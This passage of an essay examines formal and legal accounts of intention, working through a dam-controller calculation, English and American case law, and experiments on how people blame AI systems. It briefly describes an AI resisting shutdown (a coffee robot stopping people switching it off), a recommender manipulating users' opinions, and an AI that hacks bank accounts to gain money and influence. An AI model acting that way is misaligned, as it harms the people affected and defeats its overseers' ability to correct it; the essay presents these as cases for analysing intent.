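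A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, and the patient may die. To avoid implying that the surgeon intended the death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the agent must consider an intended outcome possible, and that the outcome must be the best of the possible values of its variable. They admit that this sounds odd when the best value is unlikely. We would not normally say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, even though she hopes to.

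The definition is less decisive in a variant called *loop*, where the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five people, and they survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only a variable for his death, which stops the trolley, she intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. They think the simpler model suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. A near-perfect predictor could easily imagine the man being hit and surviving, so in its model his death would be a side effect, and the closeness problem remains.

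### The guarantee test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work. Its basic idea is the *guarantee test*. Suppose an agent's action causes some outcome, and imagine that a different action were guaranteed to cause it too. If that guarantee would make the other action just as good for the agent, then the agent intends to cause the outcome.

Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurance company were going to pay him anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, however sure he is that the car will burn.

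The test also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off. If someone guaranteed any one of these steps, the robot could skip it and still deliver the coffee, so it intends all of them.

The simplest form of the test has trouble when someone acts for several reasons, the same problem that Louis's bomb illustrates. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these benefits alone would make her give. Giving also signs her up for a newsletter. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed under another action, would make that action just as good, provided that no smaller part of the set would do the same. Alice's three benefits form such a set. The newsletter doesn't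 belong in it, because the three benefits are enough without it.

A further refinement deals with luck. Imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and tries to maximize the time a user spends watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm a high score whatever it recommended. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends only this outcome, because it is the best one possible, even though the algorithm can do nothing to bring it about. Ward and colleagues reasonably think that this is the wrong way round. They drop the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one, and specify the circumstances in which the agent intends it. The full definition then requires that

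E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π′, with *Y* fixed in *W* to its values under π]

*U* is the agent's total utility, π is its policy (a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes), and π′ is the alternative policy. *Y* is the set of variables we fix, and *W* gives the circumstances in which we fix each one. Neither *Y* nor *W* may include more than necessary. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy, and the right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the fixed results were guaranteed.

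*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) is only partly right to call this approach "behavioral rather than mentalistic", because the inequality uses the agent's own beliefs and utilities. Ward and colleagues give a separate, purely behavioural version, which *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies to language models.

### From the decision to the utility

We can draw a causal model as a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. Without a path from the decision to the outcome, the agent could not influence the outcome, and without one from the outcome to its utility, it would have no reason to bring the outcome about. Bob's decision leads to the insurance payment, which affects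 his utility. His decision also leads to the destruction of Alice's car, but no arrow runs from there to his utility, so he does not intend it.

Any diagram with such a path allows the agent to intend the outcome but does not guarantee that it does, because intention also depends on the equations and probabilities. A dam controller that is indifferent to flooded homes has no arrow from the flood to its utility, so we can tell from the diagram alone that it does not intend the flood. If its designers make it count flooded homes as a loss, they add that arrow. We can then no longer tell from the diagram whether the controller intends the flood, even though the change only made it more reluctant to cause one.

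*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) uses the same path criterion to find instrumental control incentives, which an agent has when controlling a variable is a means of gaining utility. In the paper's example, an algorithm could get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. The algorithm's designers can remove this incentive by rewarding it for predicted clicks, calculated so that changes in opinion don't affect its score. It would still have a reason to recommend things people want to see.

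*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to situations with several agents. In one example, a robot patrolling a warehouse obstructs another robot. The first robot does not intend the obstruction, because it would have no incentive to patrol if its own payoff were secure. Hammond and colleagues treat the model as an objective picture that all the agents share, whereas Ward and colleagues' inequality uses the agent's own picture of the world. For ordinary agents, these pictures can differ. Louis might run over a pedestrian on his way to murder his uncle, without knowing that the pedestrian *is* his uncle. An agent with near-perfect foresight would hardly ever make such a mistake, so an accurate outside model would closely match its own.

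### The dam in numbers

The following calculation is original. It applies Ward and colleagues' minimal-set definition to the dam, using invented numbers.

Suppose that opening the gate always produces power, which is worth 10 to the controller, and floods the homes with probability *q*. A flood adds *w* to the score, so *w* is negative if the controller minds flooding homes. Doing nothing produces neither power nor a flood, but it is worth 0.5 because it saves wear on the machinery. The values simply add up. The scores are then:

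- opening the gate: 10 + *qw*
- doing nothing: 0.5
- doing nothing, with the power guaranteed: 10.5
- doing nothing, with the same chance of a flood guaranteed: 0.5 + *qw*
- doing nothing, with both guaranteed: 10.5 + *qw*

If only the flood is guaranteed, doing nothing always scores 9.5 less than opening the gate. Doing nothing always scores at least as well as opening the gate if both the flood and the power are guaranteed. The flood therefore counts as intended only if guaranteeing the power alone is not enough to make doing nothing as good. It is enough when 10.5 is at least 10 + *qw*, that is, when *qw* is at most 0.5.

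| Value of flood (*w*) | Chance of flood (*q*) | Opening the gate | Doing nothing, power guaranteed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 10 | 10.5 | flood unintended |
| −3 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 10.5 | flood unintended |
| −3 | 1 | 7 | 10.5 | flood unintended |
| +1 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 10.5 | flood unintended |
| +1 | 1 | 11 | 10.5 | flood intended |
| −20 | 0.1 | 8 | 10.5 | flood unintended |
| −20 | 1 | −10 | 10.5 | gate stays shut |

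If the controller is indifferent to the flood or dislikes it, the flood is unintended however likely it is. When *w* is −3, for example, raising *q* from 0.1 to 1 lowers the score for opening the gate, which makes it easier for guaranteed power to match that score.

A controller that likes the flood, with *w* at +1, does come to intend it once *q* passes 0.5. The flood's higher expected value to the controller explains this change better than the controller's greater knowledge of the flood does. Leaving *q* at 0.4 and raising *w* to 2 would have the same effect.

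When *w* is −20, the controller opens the gate if the chance of a flood is one in ten, but not if a flood is certain. At *q* = 1 it opens the gate only if *w* is above −9.5, so opening it shows that the controller minds the flood less than it values the power. Opening it at *q* = 0.1 shows only that *w* is above −95. We therefore learn more about how little an agent cares about a harm when it acts knowing the harm is certain, even though this doesn't show that it was aiming at the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner likewise measure blame for a harm with a separate formula that does not include intention.

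An agent can also intend a harm it dislikes. Suppose that, for the controller whose operators want the residents gone, the residents' departure is worth 10, the flood itself is worth −3, and the flood is certain to drive them out. Opening the gate scores 7. If we guarantee the flood while the gate stays shut, the residents still leave and doing nothing scores 0.5 − 3 + 10 = 7.5, so the controller would leave the gate shut. It therefore intends the flood. The power controller with *w* = −3 assigns the same value to flooded homes, but this controller differs in that the flood brings about the departure it values.

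Anyone who thinks certainty should still matter can use a separate label for side effects that the agent is certain will happen. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) considers a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that he does not intend their deaths. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) counts the explosion as intended, because it is a necessary part of the plan, and the deaths as obliquely intended.

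Ashton counts a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a threshold, given either the action or the success of the agent's aim. Conditioning on success covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of going off, since the passengers will certainly die if the bomber gets his money. With a threshold of 0.95, a power controller with a preference against flooding obliquely intends the flood at *q* = 1 but not at *q* = 0.1. This definition is as broad as Bentham's, since it implies that the bomber, who could have gone shopping instead, obliquely intends not to go shopping.

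### Choosing the alternatives and the variables

Both formal definitions compare what the agent does with a *reference set* of other things it could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that what the agent intends can depend on this set. In their example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents. If the alternative is having no job, he intends to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

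Similarly, suppose the dam controller could produce just as much power without a flood by using a relief channel, but doing so would lower its score by 4. With *w* = −3 and *q* = 1, opening the gate scores 7 and using the channel scores 6, so it opens the gate. Compared with using the channel, it intends to avoid that loss. It still doesn't intend the flood, because adding a flood would only make the channel worse. If the designers left the channel out of the reference set, they would miss that the controller flooded the homes to avoid the loss.

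Peet's contrastive intentions also depend on an alternative, but on his account the power controller does intend to flood the homes *rather than* leave the turbines idle. Under the guarantee test, the controller doesn't intend the flood even relative to that alternative, because if the flood were guaranteed, it would have no reason to leave the turbines idle.

The choice of variables causes trouble even without a closeness problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job each give her 10 units of utility, and studying takes away 1. If the grades were guaranteed, not studying would be at least as good as studying, because the job follows from the grades. If only the job were guaranteed, studying would still be better, because without it she would lose the grades. The smallest sufficient set that contains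 the grades therefore leaves out the job, so she counts as not intending to get the job she is studying for.

They get the right answer by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which also follows from good grades. Her accomplishment and the job then form a minimal set of their own. Ward and colleagues' minimal-set condition has the same gap and needs the same fix. The gap could also hide an intended harm. For example, a singer might want fame and want just as much the death of a jealous rival, who will die of shock when he hears of her success. Fame corresponds to the grades and the death to the job. Without the extra variable, she counts as intending only to become famous.

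### Results the agent could do without

The verdict about the welcome flood is also open to challenge. When *w* is +1 and *q* is 1, the controller would have opened the gate for the power alone, so the flood is only a small bonus and arguably shouldn't count as intended.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of result. They change the trolley case so that the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people, and say that the bystander then intends both to kill him and to save the five. But their definition would also count much smaller bonuses as intended. If leaving the dam's gate shut had no advantage, even a flood worth 0.01 would be intended, because doing nothing would still be worth 0.01 less than opening the gate even if the power were guaranteed.

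*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a test that avoids this, in a discussion of legal intent. An agent intends an effect if, when she acts, she would consider the action a failure without it. If the gate opens and the homes stay dry, the controller still has its power, so opening the gate was hardly a failure and the flood, though welcome, is a side effect.

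The guarantee test does reveal something that anyone running the dam would want to know. With *w* = +1 and *q* = 1, the controller would open the gate just to flood the homes if it already had power from elsewhere, because the flood is worth more to it than the 0.5 it would save by doing nothing. It is less clear that this means the controller intends the flood on an ordinary day, when it needs the power. Rozeboom's woman might be willing to ask for an unnecessary day off just to distract her supervisor, but on Rozeboom's account it doesn't follow that she intends to distract the supervisor when she asks for the day of the parade.

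The guarantee test does worse when the utilities of a plan's effects aren't additive. Suppose Strategic Bomber believes that destroying the munitions plant would win the war, and that the children's deaths alone would too. Victory is worth 10 to him either way, the deaths are worth −3, and staying at home is worth 0.5. Bombing the plant scores 7. If the children were going to die anyway, he could stay at home, still win the war and score 7.5. The guarantee test therefore implies that he intends their deaths. But he would drop the same bombs if the children had been evacuated, and he would be glad they were safe.

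But a second route to victory adds nothing once he has the first. The test shows whether the deaths *could* have brought victory, when we wanted to know whether he was relying on them. This matters for an agent with near-perfect foresight, which would know of many ways a harm it causes could have served its ends. It also means the dam calculation shows only that certainty doesn't make an unwanted harm intended when the harm does nothing to promote the agent's goals, as the flood does nothing to generate the power.

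The failure test gets this case right, since the plant's destruction alone would have won the war. But it has trouble with the earlier bomber, who equally values destroying a factory and killing the civilians inside as two ways to end the war. If either had happened without the other, her action would still have succeeded, so the failure test implies that she intends neither. The guarantee test implies that she intends both, and neither test explains how she could intend just one.

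### Outcomes that cannot happen

Ashton raises a different problem for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. To apply it to the plane bomber, we have to know how much he would value an insurance payment if the plane had not exploded. That combination is impossible by assumption, and it isn't obvious that his utility function should cover it.

Ward and colleagues' definition needs the same sort of comparison. We had to score an outcome in which the dam controller has its power with the gate shut, which is easy to imagine because another power station could supply it. An outcome in which the homes flood with the gate shut is harder to imagine, because the water would have to come from somewhere else. We also have to suppose that the controller cares about nothing in the story except the flood.

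An agent with perfect foresight makes this problem more general. It assigns probability 1 to what will follow from each of its actions and probability 0 to any outcome that mixes the results of different actions, so it never has to rank these mixed outcomes in order to choose. Two controllers could therefore make the same choice in every situation they will ever face but have different intentions because they rank the impossible outcomes differently.

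This is less worrying when we could come close to producing the outcome. Engineers could bring in power from another station and see whether the controller still opened the gate. The result would be evidence about the controller that didn't depend on the utilities someone had assigned. But explosives can't blow Foot's caver to pieces without killing him. In a case like that, the agent's utility for the outcome may be whatever the modeller chooses.

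### Taking people out of the model

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoid these comparisons. Their computer program checks actions against the doctrine of double effect, using a list of logical statements to represent what an agent knows. To find out whether a harm is a means to a later good, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm. If the good no longer follows from the remaining statements, the program treats the harm as a means, and otherwise as only a side effect.

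They tested the program on two cases in which a trolley threatens two people. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill a third person. Switching would save the two even if he weren't there, so his death is a side effect. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing the third person in front of it, so the rescue depends on his being there. Switching met all of the program's conditions, and pushing failed only the one about means. The other conditions were that the action not be forbidden, that it do enough good overall, and that the agent intend some good effect and no bad one.

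This method gives plausible answers in several cases where the guarantee test struggles. If we delete the children next to the munitions plant, destroying the plant still wins the war, so their deaths are a side effect even if those deaths would also have won it. In the loop case, the trolley doesn't stop if we delete the man on the side track. His death therefore counts as a means, and it no longer matters whether the model distinguishes hitting him from killing him. The method resembles Quinn's question about whether a plan uses its victims. It also separates the two dam controllers, because water turns the turbines whether or not anyone lives downstream, but a plan to drive out residents can't work without them.

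Deleting people is a crude way to identify means, though. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition becomes less intuitive when the same object is involved in both effects, as when someone breaks a window by hitting it with a bat. Such cases are common in medicine. Chemotherapy, for example, makes a patient's hair fall out and later cures her. If we delete the patient, there is nobody to cure, so her hair loss counts as a means to her recovery. The same would happen at the dam if the controller were generating power for the homes it floods.

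Their program also takes the agent's intentions as input or derives them from what the agent knows it ought to do, rather than from utilities. As they acknowledge, it cannot handle uncertainty either, so it could not distinguish a flood with a probability of 0.1 from one with a probability of 1. A probabilistic version might rule out the more likely flood because it does too much harm overall. But the higher probability would not make the flood a means, because the turbines would run just as well if the homes were not there.

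## Do the law and ordinary judgement treat near-certainty as intention?

On the guarantee test, a flood that the dam controller dislikes and does not need is still a side effect, even when the controller is certain it will happen. Courts have had to answer a similar question about people. In Ashton's example, a man blows up his own plane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die. He gains nothing from their deaths and would be happy for them to survive, but almost everyone would want a court to convict him of murder. English judges can do so by stretching the word "intention", while under the leading American code, knowing that the act will kill is enough for murder.

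### Virtual certainty in English law

In England, a killer commits murder only if he intended to kill or to cause really serious injury. Most other unlawful killings are manslaughter. The difficult cases are those in which the defendant wanted neither death nor injury but foresaw one or the other.

The leading decision is *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), from the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, reviewed nearly forty years of attempts to say how much foresight is enough. In 1961 the House had held that it was enough to foresee death or serious injury as "likely". In *Hyam*, in the 1970s, a woman had burned down her romantic rival's house and killed the rival's children. Three of the five judges upheld her murder conviction, but they disagreed on the threshold that anyone who defines intention by foresight has to choose. One relied on high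 probability, another on probability, and another on "a serious risk". In *Moloney* (1985), the House moved to a probability "little short of overwhelming".

The modern test comes from *Nedrick* (1986). A man with a grudge against a woman poured paraffin through her letterbox and set it alight, and her child died in the fire. He said he had only wanted to frighten her. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether the defendant had foreseen a high probability of serious injury. The Court of Appeal replaced his murder conviction with manslaughter and wrote a model instruction, under which juries may not infer intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, "barring some unforeseen intervention", and that the defendant appreciated this.

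In *Woollin*, a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution did not claim that he had wanted to kill or seriously hurt the child. The trial judge gave the jury the *Nedrick* instruction, but the next day he told them they could find intention if the man realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jury convicted the man of murder. The House of Lords held that the second instruction blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and reduced the conviction to manslaughter. It kept the virtual-certainty test from *Nedrick* but changed "infer" to "find".

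Lord Steyn summed up the test's effect as "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". This is Bentham's oblique intention with a much higher threshold. It covers the insurance bomber if he is sure that the bomb will go off in flight, but not if he knows that it will probably fail. In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, proposed a definition that would fill this gap, as Ashton's does. Under the proposal, a result is intended if the person knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events once he achieved his purpose.

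Lord Steyn accepted that his test might leave some killers guilty only of manslaughter, such as a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team. He thought this tolerable because manslaughter can carry a life sentence. Lord Hope was less willing to give up a murder conviction. He cited an earlier judge's example of a terrorist who hides a bomb in an aircraft and intends to kill the members of a class of potential victims without knowing which of them will die. That reasoning does not cover the insurance bomber, because he does not want the people on board to die.

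### Definition or evidence?

Under the *Nedrick* instruction, if the defendant did not act in order to cause a result, jurors may not find that the defendant intended it unless the defendant foresaw it as a virtual certainty. This makes foresight necessary in such cases but not sufficient, so jurors could find foresight without finding intention. Lord Steyn's summary seems to make foresight sufficient as well.

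The London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA) summarizes *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), in which a group of young men robbed another man, later came across him again, drove him to a bridge and threw him into a wide river. He could not swim, and according to one of the group he had told them so. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent to kill proved if the defendants had appreciated that death was virtually certain. The Court of Appeal held that this direction went too far, because *Woollin* had not yet made foresight of virtual certainty a definition of intention. But it upheld the convictions, and remarked that there was "very little to choose" between a rule of evidence and a rule of law once virtual certainty was required.

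The case was a poor test of the difference because the prosecution argued that the group had drowned the man to stop him from identifying them. That would make his death a means, so a jury that believed this could find intention without a rule about foresight.

In *Jogee* (2016), which concerned people who help with one crime while foreseeing that a companion may commit another, the UK Supreme Court held that foresight "may be good evidence of intention but it is not synonymous with it". But the court was discussing foresight of what *might* happen, so the decision does not settle how to treat near-certainty. The court also noted that juries may need reminding that intention differs from desire. Bank robbers, for example, may hope not to use their guns and still intend to use them if they meet resistance.

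The two readings give different results for doctors. In a 1957 murder trial, the judge, Patrick Devlin, accepted that a doctor who gives drugs solely to relieve pain does not commit murder, even if the drugs are likely to shorten the patient's life. If foresight of virtual certainty is intention, a doctor who is sure that the dose will kill intends to kill and needs some other defence. If it is only evidence of intention, a jury can decide that he intended only to relieve the pain.

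The insurance bomber is a problem for the evidence reading, however. His foresight can't be evidence that he acted in order to kill the passengers, because everyone agrees that he didn't. A jury that convicts him of murder must be using "intention" in a wider sense. So under the evidence reading, either he isn't guilty of murder or "intention" has the broad meaning that the reading was supposed to avoid.

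A commentary on the case, *Woollin: more on foresight and all that*, reads *Moloney* as treating foresight only as evidence, except where the defendant foresees a result as inevitable. The example in *Moloney* is a man who boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester. He surely intends to go there, even if he only wants to escape his pursuers. The example supports the exception less than it seems to, because flying to Manchester is his means of escape, whereas the passengers' deaths do not help the bomber get his money.

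### Purpose and knowledge in American criminal law

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, distinguishes purpose from knowledge. A person causes a result *purposely* if it is his "conscious object" to cause it. He causes it *knowingly* if he is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow from what he does. The Code defines "intentionally" as "purposely". Proof of purpose also satisfies a requirement of knowledge, but not vice versa.

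The drafters could then decide which state of mind to require for each crime. Either purpose or knowledge is enough for murder, whereas arson requires purpose, as *Mo-Vac Service Company, Inc. v. Escobedo* (Supreme Court of Texas, 2020) notes in passing. The insurance bomber destroys the plane purposely and kills the passengers knowingly, so he is a murderer without anyone having to say that he intended their deaths.

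The Code answers Sidgwick's worry about people who plead that they did not desire what they foresaw. It rejects that plea for murder without changing the meaning of "intend". An agent with near-perfect foresight would do nearly everything knowingly, so "purposely" would separate what it aims at from what it only foresees, as "directly" does in Bentham's scheme.

### "Substantially certain" harm

In tort law, which deals with claims for compensation, American courts have kept the wider meaning of intention. The *Restatement of Torts* is an influential summary of that law, also from the American Law Institute. Under its third version, a person intends a consequence if he acts in order to produce it or acts knowing that it is "substantially certain" to result.

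The second version illustrates the rule with an example that the Supreme Court of Texas quotes. A throws a bomb into B's office to kill B, knowing that B's stenographer, C, is in the room. A has no wish to hurt C but is liable to her for an intentional tort. In a less violent case in 1955, the Washington Supreme Court sent the matter back to the trial court to decide whether a five-year-old boy who moved a chair had known with substantial certainty that a woman was about to sit down where it had been.

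According to an official comment on the rule, the law treats such a person "as if he had in fact desired" the result. The words "as if" imply that he may not have desired it. On this explanation, the rule treats knowledge as equivalent to purpose when deciding who pays, but doesn't imply that they are the same state of mind.

The Texas judges thought the office bombing should count as purpose, because the bomber "deliberately intended" harm to everyone in the room. That is hard to accept, since in the example he has no wish to injure C, and injuring her does not help him kill B. Their reaction shows how easily people treat certainty as purpose when an act is violent and the victim is close by.

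### When someone will die but nobody knows who

Suppose a manufacturer sells *n* cars, each of which has a probability *p* of killing someone through a defect. If the risks are independent,

P(at least one death) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a manufacturer sells ten million cars, each with a one-in-a-million risk of causing a death, the probability of at least one death is about 0.99995, and it should expect about ten. The manufacturer can be practically certain that someone will die without knowing who. If the substantial-certainty rule applied here without limit, the manufacturer would be intentionally killing people, and so would the builders of most large bridges.

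*Mo-Vac* was a case of this kind. Fabian Escobedo drove tanker trucks for an oilfield company and died when his truck ran off the road and rolled over at about three in the morning. He had worked 137 hours in the previous eight days. A manager swore that he had warned his superior a driver was going to get killed, and that the superior had answered, "we will cross that bridge when we come to it". Under Texas law, workers' compensation insurance replaces most other claims against an employer, so Escobedo's family could sue over the injuries he suffered before he died only if the company had injured him intentionally.

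The Supreme Court of Texas ruled against the family. It held that they had to show the company believed its actions were substantially certain to cause a particular injury to a particular employee. Knowing that overworked drivers would crash sooner or later was not enough. The court contrasted an earlier case in which a specific driver faced a specific danger in a specific truck. Supervisors had told the driver to continue on badly worn tyres after one burst, and another burst sixty miles later.

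The third *Restatement* suggests a looser limit, which would apply the rule only if the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims within a localized area. The Texas judges objected that nobody can say how small the class or the area has to be. They also had a reason for strictness that applies mainly to employers. A broad reading of "intentional" would upset the bargain in which workers get quick, limited benefits without having to prove fault, and employers are protected from most lawsuits in return.

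A requirement to know who the victim will be may have merits as policy, but it can't distinguish intended from unintended harm. Suppose a blackmailer poisons one bottle in a shipment of a million because he wants a customer to die so that the company will pay him. Suppose also that a bottling company sells drinks expecting about one bottle in each shipment to be fatally contaminated. Both may be equally sure that someone will die and equally ignorant of who it will be. Lord Hope's point about a class of victims applies to the blackmailer, who intends to kill whoever drinks from the bottle. The company may be extremely careless, but it doesn't sell drinks in order to poison anyone.

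The example also suggests why certainty is a poor guide to wrongdoing at large scale. A single act that is virtually certain to kill must be extremely dangerous, but when a company sells ten million cars, the certainty that someone will die comes mostly from the number of cars. If the company halved the risk of each car and sold three times as many, a death would be even more certain.

An AI system used by very many people is in the same position as the manufacturer. If it answers a billion requests and one answer in ten million leads to a serious injury, we should expect about a hundred injuries, and the chance of none is negligible. A rule that treated near-certainty as intention without limit would count every such system as injuring people intentionally, however careful its designers had been. The result also depends on which action we assess, because the risk from one answer is tiny,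 while deploying the system makes some injuries practically certain.

Better prediction would change this. A car maker can't tell which ten of its ten million cars will kill someone, but a system with near-perfect foresight could predict, before giving each answer, whether that answer would lead to an injury. Instead of assigning a one-in-ten-million risk to each of a billion answers, it would assign a probability close to 1 to about a hundred of them and close to 0 to the rest. Each expected victim would then be a particular person, and neither the *Restatement* limit nor the stricter Texas one would exclude the harm. So these limits would protect an imprecise system acting at scale, but would give little protection to a precise one that gave the harmful answers anyway, even if it didn't give them in order to hurt anyone.

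### The chairman and the environment

The best-known experiments on how people ordinarily use these words come from Joshua Knobe, an American philosopher, in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the predicted effect follows.

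Most people who read about the harm (82%) said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the help said he had helped it intentionally. Philosophers call this asymmetry the Knobe effect.

The chairman has the same foresight in both stories and is equally indifferent to both effects. If people counted every foreseen result as intentional, the two percentages should have been about equal. If they counted a result as intentional only when the agent aimed at it, both should have been low.

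The high figure for the harm concerns whether the chairman *acted intentionally*, so it does not clearly support Bentham and Sidgwick. When Knobe asked in a follow-up study the next year whether it had been the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment, most people said no. This fits what Bratman thought we would say about the runner who knowingly wears down his heirloom sneakers. People are much readier to call a harm intentional than to say that the agent intended it, although the answers that Nolte and colleagues collected do not fit this pattern perfectly.

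Researchers disagree about why people answer differently about the harm and the help. Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of how we apply the concept of intentional action, so a bad side effect counts as intentional more easily than a good one. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people were responding to what their answers would imply in conversation. Saying that the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally sounds like excusing him, which people don't want to do.

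Edouard Machery proposed an explanation that does not depend on morality. He thinks we regard a drawback as intentional when someone knowingly accepts it for the sake of a benefit, and he tested this with a story about a man buying the largest smoothie in a shop. If the man learns that the price has gone up by a dollar and buys the drink anyway, nearly everyone says he intentionally paid the extra dollar. If he learns instead that the drink comes in a free commemorative cup, which he doesn't care about, far fewer people say he intentionally got the cup. Like the package argument, Machery's explanation depends on the agent having accepted a drawback. It would cover the homes that the dam controller floods for the sake of power, because flooding them counts against its plan.

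Another explanation is based on norms. Knobe described a businessman in Nazi Germany who knows that his profitable plan will break a racist law. People tended to say that he broke the law intentionally, though presumably few of them blamed him for it. When the plan would instead comply with the law, they tended to deny that he complied intentionally. Richard Holton argues that knowingly breaking a norm is enough for breaking it intentionally, whereas a person follows a norm intentionally only if it guides what he does. This explains the Nazi case better than an account based on blame does, but it has more trouble with the smoothie case, because paying an extra dollar breaks no norm.

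If any of these explanations is right, we should expect people to say that the dam controller intentionally floods the homes but not that it intentionally refills the marsh, even if it is equally certain of both outcomes and indifferent to both. We could learn little about the controller's plan from those judgements.

### When the agent is a machine

Experiments on how people judge machines have mostly measured blame, and their results conflict. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people blamed a robot more than a human for declining to sacrifice one person to save several. It also cites an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, set in agriculture, in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation that made the same decision.

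Their own experiments concern an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. In the first, 50 people read about a user who tells the system to make money, without saying how, and the system chooses to hack. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on several questions. The AI scored higher for causing the losses (80.4 against 42.2), for blame (78.4 against 45) and for being able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1). Participants also thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI than without the user. Of their explanations for these ratings, 26% referred to intent or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy and 18% to breaking a norm.

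The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, the user told it to make money by hacking. In another, it chose the hacking, as before. In the last, it also chose the goal, having concluded that money would increase its influence. About 160 people took part, roughly a third in each version. (The paper's exact figures don't quite agree, with 159 recruits but groups that add up to 162.)

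| What the AI chose | Cause: user / AI | Blame: user / AI | Foreseeability: user / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0 / 62.2 | 86.7 / 47.4 | 81.0 / 51.9 |
| The means | 50.9 / 79.5 | 49.7 / 73.7 | 42.3 / 68.9 |
| The goal and the means | 48.0 / 78.1 | 49.4 / 73.2 | 41.3 / 69.3 |

Letting the AI choose the means made a large difference, but letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. The foreseeability ratings are the most relevant to the law's reliance on foresight. The AI carries out the same hack in every version, yet people thought it better able to foresee the losses when it had chosen to hack than when it had followed an order. They may have assumed that a system able to devise the plan would understand it better, or they may have decided that the AI was at fault and then credited it with more foresight. Either way, a jury's view of what an AI system foresaw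 might not be independent of its view of who was to blame.

In another experiment, with 160 people, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money. A human who chose to hack received an average blame rating of about 94, compared with about 74 for an AI that made the same choice. The gap was wider when the hacking was ordered, at about 87 for the human and 47 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado think people see the AI as less free to refuse.

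Other versions added the company that had developed the system, or split the AI into a language model and a separate tool that it instructed. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. When the AI had chosen the means, splitting it cut the user's causal rating from 50.9 to 25.0, although the user had done the same thing in both versions.

These experiments did not ask whether the AI intended the harm. The harm is also not clearly a side effect, because the AI makes money by taking it from other people's accounts. The insurance bomber case or the dam case would better test whether people treat near-certainty as intention. Researchers could tell two groups the dam story, with a flood probability of 0.1 for one group and 1 for the other, and ask whether the controller floods the homes intentionally and whether it intends to flood them.

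### What ordinary judgement can settle

Results like these are good evidence about how people use words. An English judge who leaves "intention" to the jury without defining it relies on the jurors' own understanding of the word. If they use "he did it intentionally" and "he intended it" interchangeably, they may convict a defendant of murder because the harm was bad and he knew about it. The Knobe effect is therefore a practical reason to prefer the *Model Penal Code*'s separate questions about purpose and knowledge.

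The same results count against anyone who defends the broad definition as a report of ordinary usage, though Sidgwick did not defend it that way. A survey also could not show that a reasons account is correct about a particular machine. Even if 80% of people said that the dam controller intended the flood, the controller would still have no reason to open the gate wider when the water stopped short of the homes.

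## Do capable AI systems foresee side effects, and can we tell what they act for?

So far, the dam example has specified the probability of a flood and the value of each outcome. We rarely have either for a real AI system, so we need evidence about the particular system to learn what it foresees and what it is trying to achieve. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind partly support the assumption that any system capable of running a dam well would know about the flood.

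### What a robust agent has to learn

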